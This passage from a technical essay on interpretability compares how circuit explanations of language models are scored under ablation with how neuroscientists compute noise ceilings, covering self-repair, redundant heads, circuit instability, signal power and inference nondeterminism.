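The misranking rates in the first column (13.2% to 24.4%) are less alarming than they look, because the average losses are between one and two points and many of the misranked pairs are therefore nearly tied. Answer agreement is also measured under ablation, with values from other prompts. The first column therefore compares two measures taken under the same kind of distortion, and we can't tell from either which circuit is closer to what happens in the intact model. Misranking is more common in the other two columns partly because their faithfulness scores use a different ablation from the answer agreement they are checked against.

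Those columns still show how much the choice of replacement matters, because the circuits and their answer agreement are the same throughout. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues built the competing circuits by swapping connections in and out of published ones. On the greater-than task, the misranking rate was 4.4% when the replacement values came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on the held-out prompts by an average of 25.5 points.

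To test whether the altered inputs were responsible, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs in which the wrong order held on both sets of prompts and the loss was at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the surrounding signals to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals whose restoration put the better circuit first on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

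This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the signals around a circuit, but weaker evidence about how much of a residue is artificial. The search could try up to 50 sets of signals per case, which left some room for luck, although a set also had to work on new prompts. More importantly, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a restored signal may supply information that the circuit cannot compute. In that case the circuit is missing something, and its original low score was fair.

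### Backup components

Ablation can also make the surviving components compensate, which hides the damage. For example, other heads take over when Name Mover Heads are disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar with whole layers when language models recall facts. Ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for such backups.

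Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit with the drop in that logit after ablating the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have compensated for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

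Layer normalization causes some of this repair, without any backup component. This step rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a language model computes its logits. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that is left, including the other components' support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

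Another part comes from components that normally counteract the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the input that makes the neuron subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McDougall and colleagues found that the Negative Name Mover Heads do this in the indirect-object circuit. When the Name Mover Heads are ablated, the negative heads attend less to the correct name and suppress it less. The Backup Name Mover Heads instead attend to the name more and copy it.

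Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was there all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it does not distinguish true from false, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later unit, such as a single neuron, contributed to the correct verdict:

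$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A unit with a negative $\gamma$ opposes the signal in the intact model, and its opposition weakens in proportion to the signal. A true backup would instead stay at its resting level until the signal was lost, then switch on. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

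On this account, zeros, averages and values from other prompts all set $\lambda$ to a level that the experimenter did not choose and that differs from prompt to prompt. That could explain some of the variability that Rushing and Nanda saw. An explanation of the intact model would also need to include the opposing heads, since they are active on every prompt, but it wouldn't need a separate backup mechanism. The evidence is still narrow. The main experiments cover a single true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

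### Arrangements that single ablations miss

Because of redundancy, a test can also find no unexplained behavior when the explanation is missing part of the mechanism, as in the example of a model with two identical circuits. The same can happen on a smaller scale, when either of two heads is enough to activate a third. Ablating either of the first two alone has no effect, so a search that removes whatever seems unnecessary will drop one of them.

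Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all of its inputs, and in what they call an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. One can tell the three apart by running the test in both directions:

| Arrangement | Remove one input from a normal run | Restore one input in an altered run |
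|---|---|---|
| AND | Effect disappears | Nothing happens |
| OR | Nothing happens | Effect returns |
| ADDER | Part of the effect disappears | Part of the effect returns |

Most circuit searches only remove signals from a normal run, so they find AND gates but miss some or all of the inputs to OR gates. Chen and colleagues ran existing search methods on GPT-2 small in both directions, removing signals and restoring them. The combined circuits matched the model about as well as ordinary circuits of the same size. But deleting the combined circuits from the full model did more damage than deleting ordinary ones, which suggests that fewer substitutes remained in the rest of the model. In the indirect-object task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always had the same function, as backups would, while AND gates tended to join components with different functions.

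The sorting depends on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much larger, the sorting will mislabel some ADDER connections as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues note that other arrangements may exist, such as one in which either input works alone but both together do not.

### New samples and new wordings

When a search keeps only one input to an OR gate, which one it keeps may depend on the order of the search or its random starting values. Repeated searches can therefore return different circuits for the same behavior. Chen and colleagues found that searching in both directions reduced this randomness. The circuits also vary with the choice of prompts.

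Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change with the data. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random, with repetition, from the original one, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of the same size means sharing about 72% of their connections. The circuits also gave a different answer from the model on 44% of prompts on average, so many of them were poor explanations, apart from how much they varied.

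Some of the variation comes from the search method and some from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly, by ablating it on one indirect-object prompt at a time, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's faster gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Wu and colleagues changed the formula for these estimates and found circuits at least as stable across samples as those from EAP-IG, and often more stable.

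The evidence on wording seems to conflict. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from paraphrased datasets overlapped more than circuits from resampled ones, with an average index of 0.799. Wu and colleagues found different circuits for different sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups, and their circuits had much in common within a group but shared almost nothing between groups.

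The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Méloux and colleagues found one circuit per dataset, so differences between individual prompts could average out. Wu and colleagues found one circuit per prompt and compared the circuits across templates. Méloux and colleagues' average of 0.799 also leaves out subject–verb agreement, because they did not paraphrase those prompts.

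If a circuit fits badly because of which prompts happened to be sampled, a larger sample or a better search should help. But if the model processes two templates differently, a circuit found on one omits part of the mechanism for the other, and the unexplained behavior is not just an artifact of the test. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

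However, a poor fit on one prompt does not prove that the prompt needs a different circuit, since the search may have missed a good one. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that EAP-IG failed to find a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small for one indirect-object prompt. Running the same search on paraphrases of that prompt found small circuits that reproduced the model's behavior on the original.

### Checks for residue of this kind

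The simplest check is to keep the circuit fixed and change the ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with averages in place of zeros for this reason, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads both by removing them and by replacing signals in two directions. If the unexplained portion changes a lot, the percentage from any one test is weak evidence about the circuit. If it stays about the same, the test is less likely to have created it, though all the ablations might share a flaw.

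*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends relying on mean ablation alone. It argues that unnatural signals should hurt performance much more often than they help, so the test is unlikely to make an explanation look better than it is. Even if that is generally true, the indirect-object circuit is an exception, since it scored above 100% in some of the tests by Miller and colleagues. The argument also implies that mean ablation usually makes the unexplained residue too large, which is a reason not to treat all of it as missing mechanism.

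Other checks target particular causes:

- To find out whether rescaling is responsible, Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the layer normalization factor at its normal value during the ablation. Any part of the discrepancy that then disappears was due to rescaling.
- To detect redundancy, one can restore signals in an altered run as well as removing them from a normal one, as Chen and colleagues do.
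- To see whether an extreme percentage comes from a small denominator, one can look at the raw gap between circuit and model on that prompt.
- To measure the effect of the sample, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap and how much their error varies.

Restoring signals from the intact model, as Geng and colleagues did, can show where the sensitivity lies, but a better score afterwards could mean either that the test had disturbed the circuit or that the circuit lacks something it needs. Setting the restored connections to a fixed average can help distinguish the two. If the circuit does just as well, it needed only a normal level of input, and the original replacement had lowered the score. If it does well only with values from the same prompt, those connections probably carry information about the prompt, and the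 explanation should include whatever computes it.

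## How neuroscience computes a noise ceiling

Changing the ablation can expose residue that the test created, but it does not help with residue that comes from randomness. Neuroscientists have standard ways to measure random residue, because neurons' responses vary. When an experimenter plays an animal the same sound ten times, a neuron in its auditory cortex usually fires a different number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) each time. A model that predicts the response from the sound makes the same prediction all ten times, so it can't be right about every response. Even a perfect model would therefore score below 100%, and its score is called the noise ceiling.

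Without a noise ceiling, a middling score is hard to interpret. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and recorded responses could come from an excellent model of a very variable neuron or a poor model of a reliable neuron (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016, *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*).

### Separating signal from noise

Sahani and Linden (2002), in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, worked out how to distinguish these cases by repeating the stimulus. They divided each recording into short time bins and counted the spikes in each bin. The response on trial $n$ is then a sum of two parts:

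$$r_n(t) = s(t) + \eta_n(t)$$

The signal, $s$, is the part that recurs whenever the stimulus does, and the noise, $\eta_n$, is everything else. Sahani and Linden call the variance of each part over time its power. The signal power, $SP$, is the explainable variance. Nobody can observe it directly, because every recording contains noise, but an experimenter can measure two quantities that depend on it. One is the variance of a single trial, and the other is the variance of the average over $N$ trials, $\bar r$. Their expected values are:

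$$\overline{\mathrm{Var}(r_n)} = SP + NP \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar r) = SP + \frac{NP}{N}$$

Averaging leaves the signal unchanged, while the noise power, $NP$, shrinks because independent fluctuations partly cancel. Multiplying the second equation by $N$ and subtracting the first removes the noise:

$$SP = \frac{N\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar r) - \overline{\mathrm{Var}(r_n)}}{N-1}$$

The derivation requires the noise to be independent across trials. If a fluctuation not caused by the stimulus occurs at the same moment on several trials, the formula counts it as signal. The derivation makes few other assumptions. The noise doesn't have to be normally distributed, it can be larger when the signal is stronger, and it can carry over from one time bin to the next within a trial.

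### A worked example

Suppose a neuron has a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 12 per trial, and an experimenter records 10 trials. A single trial has a variance of 4 + 12 = 16, and the average of the ten has a variance of 4 + 12/10 = 5.2. From these two measurements, the formula recovers the signal variance: (10 × 5.2 − 16)/9 = 4.

A perfect model predicts the signal exactly and none of the noise. The most it can explain of the averaged response is

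$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{SP}{SP + NP/N} = \frac{4}{5.2} = 77\%$$

Suppose a real model's predictions have a correlation of 0.70 with the averaged response. The square of the correlation gives the share of variance explained, assuming the predictions are scaled as well as possible, so the model explains 49% of the variance. No model could explain more than 77%, so this one explains 49/77, or about 64%, of the variance that can be explained. Of the 51% it leaves unexplained, 23 percentage points are noise and 28 are variance that a better model could explain.

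The raw score also depends heavily on how many trials the experimenter averages:

| Trials averaged | Ceiling | Variance the same model explains | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| 10 | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| 100 | 97% | 62% | 64% |

The same model of the same neuron can therefore score 16% on single trials and 62% on long averages.

### Why one corrected score can be negative

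There are two common ways to correct a model's score with the signal power. With $y$ for the averaged response and $\hat y$ for the prediction, signal power explained is

$$SPE = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y) - \mathrm{Var}(y - \hat y)}{SP} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,\hat y) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}{SP}$$

The normalized correlation is the raw correlation divided by the highest correlation a perfect model could reach, which is the square root of the ceiling on variance explained. Schoppe and colleagues showed that this simplifies to

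$$CC_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,\hat y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)\; SP}}$$

In the worked example, the highest possible correlation is √0.77, or 0.88. The normalized correlation is therefore 0.70/0.88 = 0.80, and its square is again 64%.

Signal power explained has no lower limit, because it subtracts the variance of the prediction. Suppose a prediction for the same neuron has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 2 with the response. Its $SPE$ is (4 − 5)/4, or −25%, even though its normalized correlation is 0.45, which corresponds to 20% of the explainable variance. A model that predicts a constant firing rate gets an $SPE$ of zero, so it appears to do better.

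Schoppe and colleagues produced a negative $SPE$ by mixing random noise into a neural network's predictions. When the mixture was 60% noise, $SPE$ fell to −39%, although the prediction still followed some of the major peaks in the neuron's firing. Negative values can also distort an average over many neurons. For 77 neurons in ferret auditory cortex, the mean $SPE$ was 15%, but would have been over 19% if the negative values had counted as zero.

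The two scores differ only in how they treat scale. If we multiply a prediction by the best-fitting constant, its $SPE$ rises to equal the square of its normalized correlation. In the example above, shrinking the prediction to 40% of its size raises $SPE$ from −25% to 20%. Schoppe and colleagues prefer the normalized correlation because errors of scale are easy to fix and are weak evidence about whether a model has captured the neuron's behavior. That is reasonable for choosing among models that will be rescaled anyway. But an explanation that is supposed to predict how strongly a neuron responds fails if it gets the size of the response wrong, and the normalized correlation doesn't measure that error.

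### Split-half ceilings

Another way to estimate the ceiling is to compare the data with themselves. The experimenter divides the ten trials at random into two groups of five, averages each group, and correlates the averages. In the worked example, each average has a variance of 4 + 12/5 = 6.4, of which 4 is signal, so the expected correlation $\rho$ is 4/6.4 = 0.625. This understates the reliability of the full recording because each half has only five trials. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

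$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho} = \frac{1.25}{1.625} = 0.77$$

This gives the same ceiling on variance explained as before. The answer varies slightly with how the trials are split, and 20 trials can be split in half in 92,378 ways, so researchers usually average over a random selection of splits. Schoppe and colleagues recommend calculating signal power directly, which doesn't depend on the choice of split.

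The 0.77 is also the correlation expected between two separate ten-trial averages. A perfect model would reach a higher correlation, 0.88, because its prediction contains no noise, whereas a second recording does. Using 0.77 as the maximum would make the model in the example appear to achieve 91% of the possible correlation instead of 80%. Sahani and Linden warned that comparing a model with the agreement between repeated responses tends to make the model look too good.

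*Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) compares several ways to estimate the ceiling for functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. It derives a formula for the ceiling that doesn't require splitting the data or running simulations. The formula agreed closely with the split-half estimate when it was based on how much responses varied between scanning runs.

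The noise ceiling accounts for noise in the data used to test a model, but it is calculated as if there were unlimited data for fitting it. With limited data, a researcher will get some parameters wrong even in the right kind of model, and the model will fall short of the ceiling for that reason alone. A gap between a model's score and the ceiling is therefore not always evidence that the theory behind the model is wrong.

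### Bracketing a whole class of models

Sahani and Linden had to solve this problem to find out how much of the signal power in an auditory neuron's response the best possible linear model could capture. A linear model takes a sound's spectrogram, which records how loud each frequency is at each moment, multiplies every entry from the recent past by a fixed weight, and adds up the results to predict the neuron's firing rate. Such models are popular, but earlier studies disagreed about how well they work.

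The recordings came from the auditory cortex of six mice and four rats, which were under anesthesia while random sequences of short tones played. Each sequence lasted 60 seconds, and the animals heard it either 10 or 20 times. Of 205 recordings, 92 had signal power more than one standard error above zero, and the rest of the analysis used only those. The linear models predicted the response in each 20-millisecond bin from the preceding 300 milliseconds of sound.

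For each recording, Sahani and Linden computed two scores that bracket the best linear model:

- The score on the data used to fit the model is too high, because the fitted weights have partly adapted to the noise in those data.
- The score on held-out data is too low, because the same errors in the weights make predictions of new responses worse.

The bracket was too wide to be useful on noisy recordings, where the training score could exceed the signal power and the held-out score could fall below zero. Sahani and Linden therefore plotted both scores against each recording's noise level and extended the two trends to zero noise, where the training score was about 40% of the signal power and the held-out score about 18%. This means linear models could capture, on average, between 18% and 40% of the part of the response that the sound reliably produced.

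The two trends should meet at zero noise if the neurons are linear. To check this, Sahani and Linden simulated neurons that were linear except that their firing rates could not go below zero. Both scores were close to 100%, so the method was not causing the low scores for real neurons. A linear model can approximate a nonlinear neuron fairly well on the sounds used to fit it but less well on new ones, which explains the gap that remained in the real data. Adding a curve that converted the linear model's output into a firing rate raised the held-out score by only about three percentage points.

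At least 60% of the signal power was therefore repeatable behavior that no linear model could explain. The shortfall in the raw scores came partly from noise and partly from the failure of the linear theory. The 60% figure may not apply to other sounds because, as Sahani and Linden note, the neurons' responses to random tones might be unusually nonlinear.

### Ceilings from other subjects

Repeated trials show how consistent one individual's responses are. But a general theory of vision or hearing can't be expected to predict the peculiarities of each brain, so researchers who test such theories often estimate the ceiling from the agreement between subjects. They usually report it as a range.

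Suppose ten people take part in a study, and half of the variance in each person's responses is common to everyone. The other half is individual, including both measurement noise and lasting differences between brains. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone can explain at most 50% of the variance. The researchers can't observe the common part by itself, but they can estimate it by averaging over people:

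- For the upper bound, they compare each person with the average of all ten. Because that average includes the person's own data, it matches some of their individual variation too, and the result is 55%.
- For the lower bound, they compare each person with the average of the other nine. The peculiarities of nine people don't cancel completely, so this average is an imperfect estimate of the common part, and the result is 45%.

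With five people the bounds would be 40% and 60%, and with a very large group they would converge on 50%. A model that scores between the bounds may be as good as a general model can get. It may still miss much of what is consistent in any one person, because this ceiling counts lasting differences between people as unexplainable.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose making consistency between individuals the standard for models of the brain. On their proposal, a model passes when it resembles an animal's brain as closely as another animal's brain does. The test works as follows:

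1. Choose a measure of similarity. Neurons in two animals do not correspond one to one, so a common choice is to fit a regression that predicts one animal's neurons from the other's and then score its predictions on new stimuli.
2. Compute the similarity between every pair of animals.
3. Compute the similarity between the model and each animal.
4. Test whether the two sets of values could come from the same distribution, and check that the model is not systematically further from the animals than they are from each other.

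Trial-to-trial noise lowers all of these similarities, so Feather and colleagues correct for it. If $r_{A\to B}$ is the raw correlation between animal B's responses and the predictions from animal A, the corrected value is

$$\frac{r_{A\to B}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{map}} \times r_B}}$$

where $r_B$ is the agreement between two halves of B's trials, and $r_{\text{map}}$ is the agreement between predictions made from separate halves of the data. If the raw correlation is 0.50 and the two reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.625, for example, the corrected value is 0.71. The rest of the shortfall should then reflect differences between the animals, or too little data to see what they share.

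Feather and colleagues point out that similarity between brains is usually lower than the ceiling from repeated trials in one subject, and that papers tend to report it only in their supplements. Using this similarity as the ceiling changes how much seems to be left to explain. On a standard set of recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, models reach about 90% of the consistency between animals. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex, the best models are still far below the consistency between animals.

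One objection is that the standard may be too easy to meet, because agreement between animals looks lower than it is when experimenters record too few neurons or show too few stimuli. In mouse visual cortex, extrapolating to larger numbers of neurons brings the agreement close to 1.0, which suggests that much of the apparent difference between mice came from recording too few neurons. Feather and colleagues accept that the measured value is a lower bound and recommend checking whether it rises as the dataset grows. A model can also exceed the measured value by resembling an average brain more closely than any single animal does.

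A more basic weakness is that passing partly means failing to find a difference. With only a few animals, a statistical test will often miss a real difference. The gap between the model and the animals, with its margin of error, is therefore more informative than whether the model passes.

### When the noise has a cause

All of these methods count variation as noise if it does not recur when the stimulus is repeated or from one subject to the next. Such variation is not necessarily random. Sahani and Linden say that some of it may reflect meaningful changes in the animal's internal state, which count as noise in a model of the response to sound. Recording the relevant variable makes part of this noise explainable.

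Movement is such a variable in mice. In *Facemap*, Syeda, Zhong and colleagues (2023) filmed the faces of mice in complete darkness while recording about 50,000 neurons at a time. They tracked points on the eyes, whiskers and nose, and trained a neural network to predict the neurons' activity from how these points moved. The predictions captured 43.2% of the explainable variance in visual cortex, although the mice had nothing to look at. In an experiment with repeated pictures, this kind of activity would mostly count as noise, because a mouse doesn't move its face the same way each time it sees a picture.

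The 43.2% is relative to a different type of ceiling. There was no stimulus to repeat, so Syeda and colleagues estimated the explainable variance by predicting each neuron's activity from that of others recorded at the same time. Only 9.4% of the variance in visual cortex was explainable this way, and facial movements accounted for 4.1% of the total variance. These movements therefore explain much of the variation that neurons share but little of a single neuron's moment-to-moment activity. The result also depends on the quality of the model, since a linear model using the same tracked points explained less than half as much. A weaker analysis would have made more of the movement-related activity look like noise.

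The finding does not carry over to monkeys. In *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023) filmed two macaques while recording 900 units (roughly, neurons) in three regions of visual cortex. A model that included the stimulus, the task and the animals' movements explained 9.8% of the variance in the units' activity, and the model without the movements explained 9.67%.

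Even this small contribution came mostly from changes in what the monkeys saw. Movements helped predict 67% of the units when the monkeys looked around freely, but 5% when they kept their eyes on a fixed point and the experimenters knew what image fell on the retina. This is probably because face movements tend to accompany blinks and eye movements, which change the image. The movements stood in for visual input that the model lacked. This can't explain the results in mice, which were recorded in darkness.

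The percentages from the two species aren't directly comparable. Talluri and colleagues used a linear model and measured responses in 16-millisecond bins, whereas Syeda and colleagues used bins of about 300 milliseconds. Single neurons are much less predictable in the shorter bins, which lowers all of Talluri and colleagues' percentages. The drop from 67% to 5% is stronger evidence because both figures come from the same monkeys and the same method.

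Other unrecorded variables can matter more than body movements. In one of the macaques, attention to the part of the scene that drives a neuron changed the neuron's activity by about ten times as much as body movements did. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* (2025) combined the stimulus, the animals' behavior and the brain's internal state, inferred from electrical rhythms in the cortex. Together these accounted for 27% of the variability of single neurons in visual cortex and 53% of the variance in a population's average activity.

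In principle, none of the variation has to be random. Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues (2015), in *Where's the Noise?*, simulated a network with no randomness, made of simple neurons that fire only when their total input crosses a threshold. The connections between neurons changed with experience, and each neuron adjusted its threshold to keep its activity within a normal range. After learning, the neurons fired at irregular intervals that statistically resembled a random process, as neurons in the cortex do. Their responses to the same input also varied from one presentation to the next.

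The responses differed because the network was never in quite the same state when the input arrived. A ceiling calculated from repeated trials would be below 100% for this network, yet someone who knew its full state could predict every spike. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment on the visual cortex of cats that suggests something similar happens in real brains. In that experiment, Arieli and colleagues could predict most of the variation between trials from the activity just before the stimulus appeared. The simulation shows that a deterministic network can look noisy, but not that the brain is deterministic, and adding a little real noise to the network gave similar results.

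A noise ceiling therefore depends on which variables were recorded. In the worked example, 77% is the ceiling for models that use only the stimulus. A model that also used data on the animal's movements, its attention or the activity of neighboring neurons could exceed that ceiling on individual trials. Whether such a ceiling makes sense for a language model depends on what varies when someone repeats a prompt.

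### The other 85% of visual cortex

Noise ceilings also apply only to the neurons that researchers have recorded. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk that accompanied a book chapter he wrote with David Field, Olshausen (2004) tried to take the unrecorded neurons into account. V1 is the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process most visual information and one of the most studied parts of the brain. Olshausen and Field multiplied two fractions to estimate how much of V1's function was understood.

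The first fraction is the share of V1 neurons that experiments had adequately sampled. Electrodes miss neurons with small spikes, which Olshausen put at 5–10% of the total. Another 5–10% don't respond to the stimuli that experimenters use, and 50–60% fire so rarely that experimenters tend to overlook them. These groups partly overlap, and Olshausen considered 40% a generous estimate of what remained.

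The second fraction is the share of the variance in those neurons' responses that standard models explain under natural conditions, which he put at 30–40%. The product is

$$0.4 \times (0.3 \text{ to } 0.4) = 0.12 \text{ to } 0.16$$

This leaves 84–88% of V1's function not understood, or about 85%.

The multiplication counts every neuron outside the sample as completely unexplained, although the standard models might work for some of them. It also treats explained variance as a measure of understanding, but neither explained variance nor faithfulness measures understanding.

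Noise might also account for part of the 85%, if the 30–40% is a share of all the variance rather than the explainable part, but correcting for it would not change the total much. With the worked example's ceiling of 77%, a model that explains 35% of all the variance explains 45% of the explainable part, so the correction lowers the share of V1 not understood only from 86% to 82%. Even a perfect model of the sampled neurons would leave that share at 60%, because most of the estimate comes from neurons that nobody had adequately studied.

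## What ceiling applies to a neural network

The case for a noise ceiling is a short argument:

1. The behavior varies when someone repeats the experiment.
2. Even a perfect explanation could not predict the variation.
3. An explanation should not lose credit for failing to predict what no explanation could.

If all three premises hold, the best possible score is below 100%, and only a shortfall from that best score counts against an explanation. The first premise is obviously true for a neuron in a live animal. For a neural network, whether it is true depends on what counts as repeating the experiment, and each kind of repetition implies its own ceiling. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights again, draw another token from the same probabilities, send the prompt to a busy server a second time, or train a new copy of the network.

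### The same computation, run twice

The first premise is false because the logits never vary when the weights, the input and the arithmetic are fixed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) extends this to ablation, which changes one of the network's equations but adds no randomness. A circuit's score varies only because researchers choose prompts and replacement values at random.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran language models twice on the same inputs under the same conditions, as a control for another experiment. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, had the same most probable token in both runs for all 32,640 predictions.

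In the formula that Sahani and Linden's method supplies for neurons, the noise power is then zero:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{SP}{SP + 0} = 100\%$$

None of the 13% that the indirect-object circuit fails to recover is noise. Wang and colleagues computed their averages, 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, from logits, so repeating the test with the same prompts and replacement values would give the same averages. The 0.46 difference must come from the ablation, from mechanisms the circuit leaves out, or from detail too irregular to describe briefly.

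The full network reaches a ceiling of 100% by definition, but a short explanation may not be able to. A noise ceiling does not depend on the length of the explanation.

### Sampled tokens

Sampling makes the first premise true. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program that runs it draws one at random. The chance that two runs produce the same token is

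$$0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$$

The best way to predict the token is to always name the most probable one, which is right 70% of the time, so the ceiling on predicting individual tokens is 70%. The 54% agreement between runs understates this ceiling, just as agreement between two noisy recordings of a neuron understates how well a perfect model of that neuron could do.

Neither figure limits an explanation of how the model arrives at the probabilities, which are the same on every run. An explanation that yields 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has reproduced everything the network did. Scoring it against sampled tokens can even make it look worse than a cruder explanation:

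| Explanation | How often it matches a sampled token | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the exact probabilities and draws a token from them | 54% | 0 |
| Always gives the most probable token | 70% | Infinite |

The KL divergence in the second row is infinite because that explanation gives no probability at all to tokens that the model does produce.

The mathematics of KL divergence shows where the randomness goes. Suppose an explanation gives the tokens probabilities $Q$, and we penalize it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whichever token the model produced. The average penalty is

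$$-\sum_i P(i)\ln Q(i) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i P(i)\ln P(i)}_{0.80} \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The first term on the right, 0.80 in this example, is the loss from random sampling, which remains even if the explanation is perfect. The KL divergence is the additional loss from the explanation's errors. It already excludes the randomness, so a researcher who scores a circuit by KL divergence doesn't need to allow for it again.

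The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because programs usually sample with a pseudorandom number generator, whose output depends only on a starting number called the seed. Anyone who knew the seed and the probabilities could predict every token. But the seed is not part of the network, so an explanation of the network has no reason to include it.

### Rounding and batch size

Users can turn sampling off by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero. In practice, the same prompt often still gets different answers, even though the program then always takes the most probable token.

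*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The company requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

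The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰ after rounding, and subtracting 10²⁰ then leaves 0. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so the logits shift slightly as traffic changes. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can swap them, and the model then continues its answer from a different word.

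When Thinking Machines Lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions matched. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the effect of addition order from sampling, since the output can vary even when the hardware generates no random numbers.

The first premise holds for someone using a busy server. The best single guess at the whole Feynman text would be right 78 times in 1,000, a ceiling of 7.8%, although the ceiling for the first 102 tokens would be 100%. But the second premise fails because the batch size, which a researcher can control, determines the result.

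Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also object to calling these shifts noise, and describe them instead as a small set of arithmetic paths. In one of their tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the software used the same order of addition for all three. In another, batching changed the gap between the top two logits in more than half of the predictions when the text was 256 tokens long, but in none when it was 512. A ceiling estimated from such repetitions would largely reflect the software.

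They also measured how much the number format matters. The table compares Qwen2.5-0.5B running on one text at a time with the same model running on batches of 32. Float16 and bfloat16 are both 16-bit formats, but bfloat16 keeps fewer digits.

| Number format | Typical change in the gap between the top two logits | Changes of top token in 32,640 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.000012 | 0 |
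| float16 | 0.011 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.084 | 320 |

In a separate float16 test, the top token changed 62 times, each time where the gap was below 0.05. The gap was that small in 4.3% of the predictions.

These shifts are too small to explain much of what circuits leave unexplained. The gap between the top two logits is a logit difference, so shifts in it can be compared with the indirect-object circuit's shortfall of 0.46. That shortfall is more than five times the typical shift in bfloat16, more than forty times the shift in float16 and tens of thousands of times the shift in 32-bit. GPT-2 small may be somewhat more or less sensitive to rounding than Qwen. But the 0.46 is an average over many prompts, so rounding errors in opposite directions would partly cancel.

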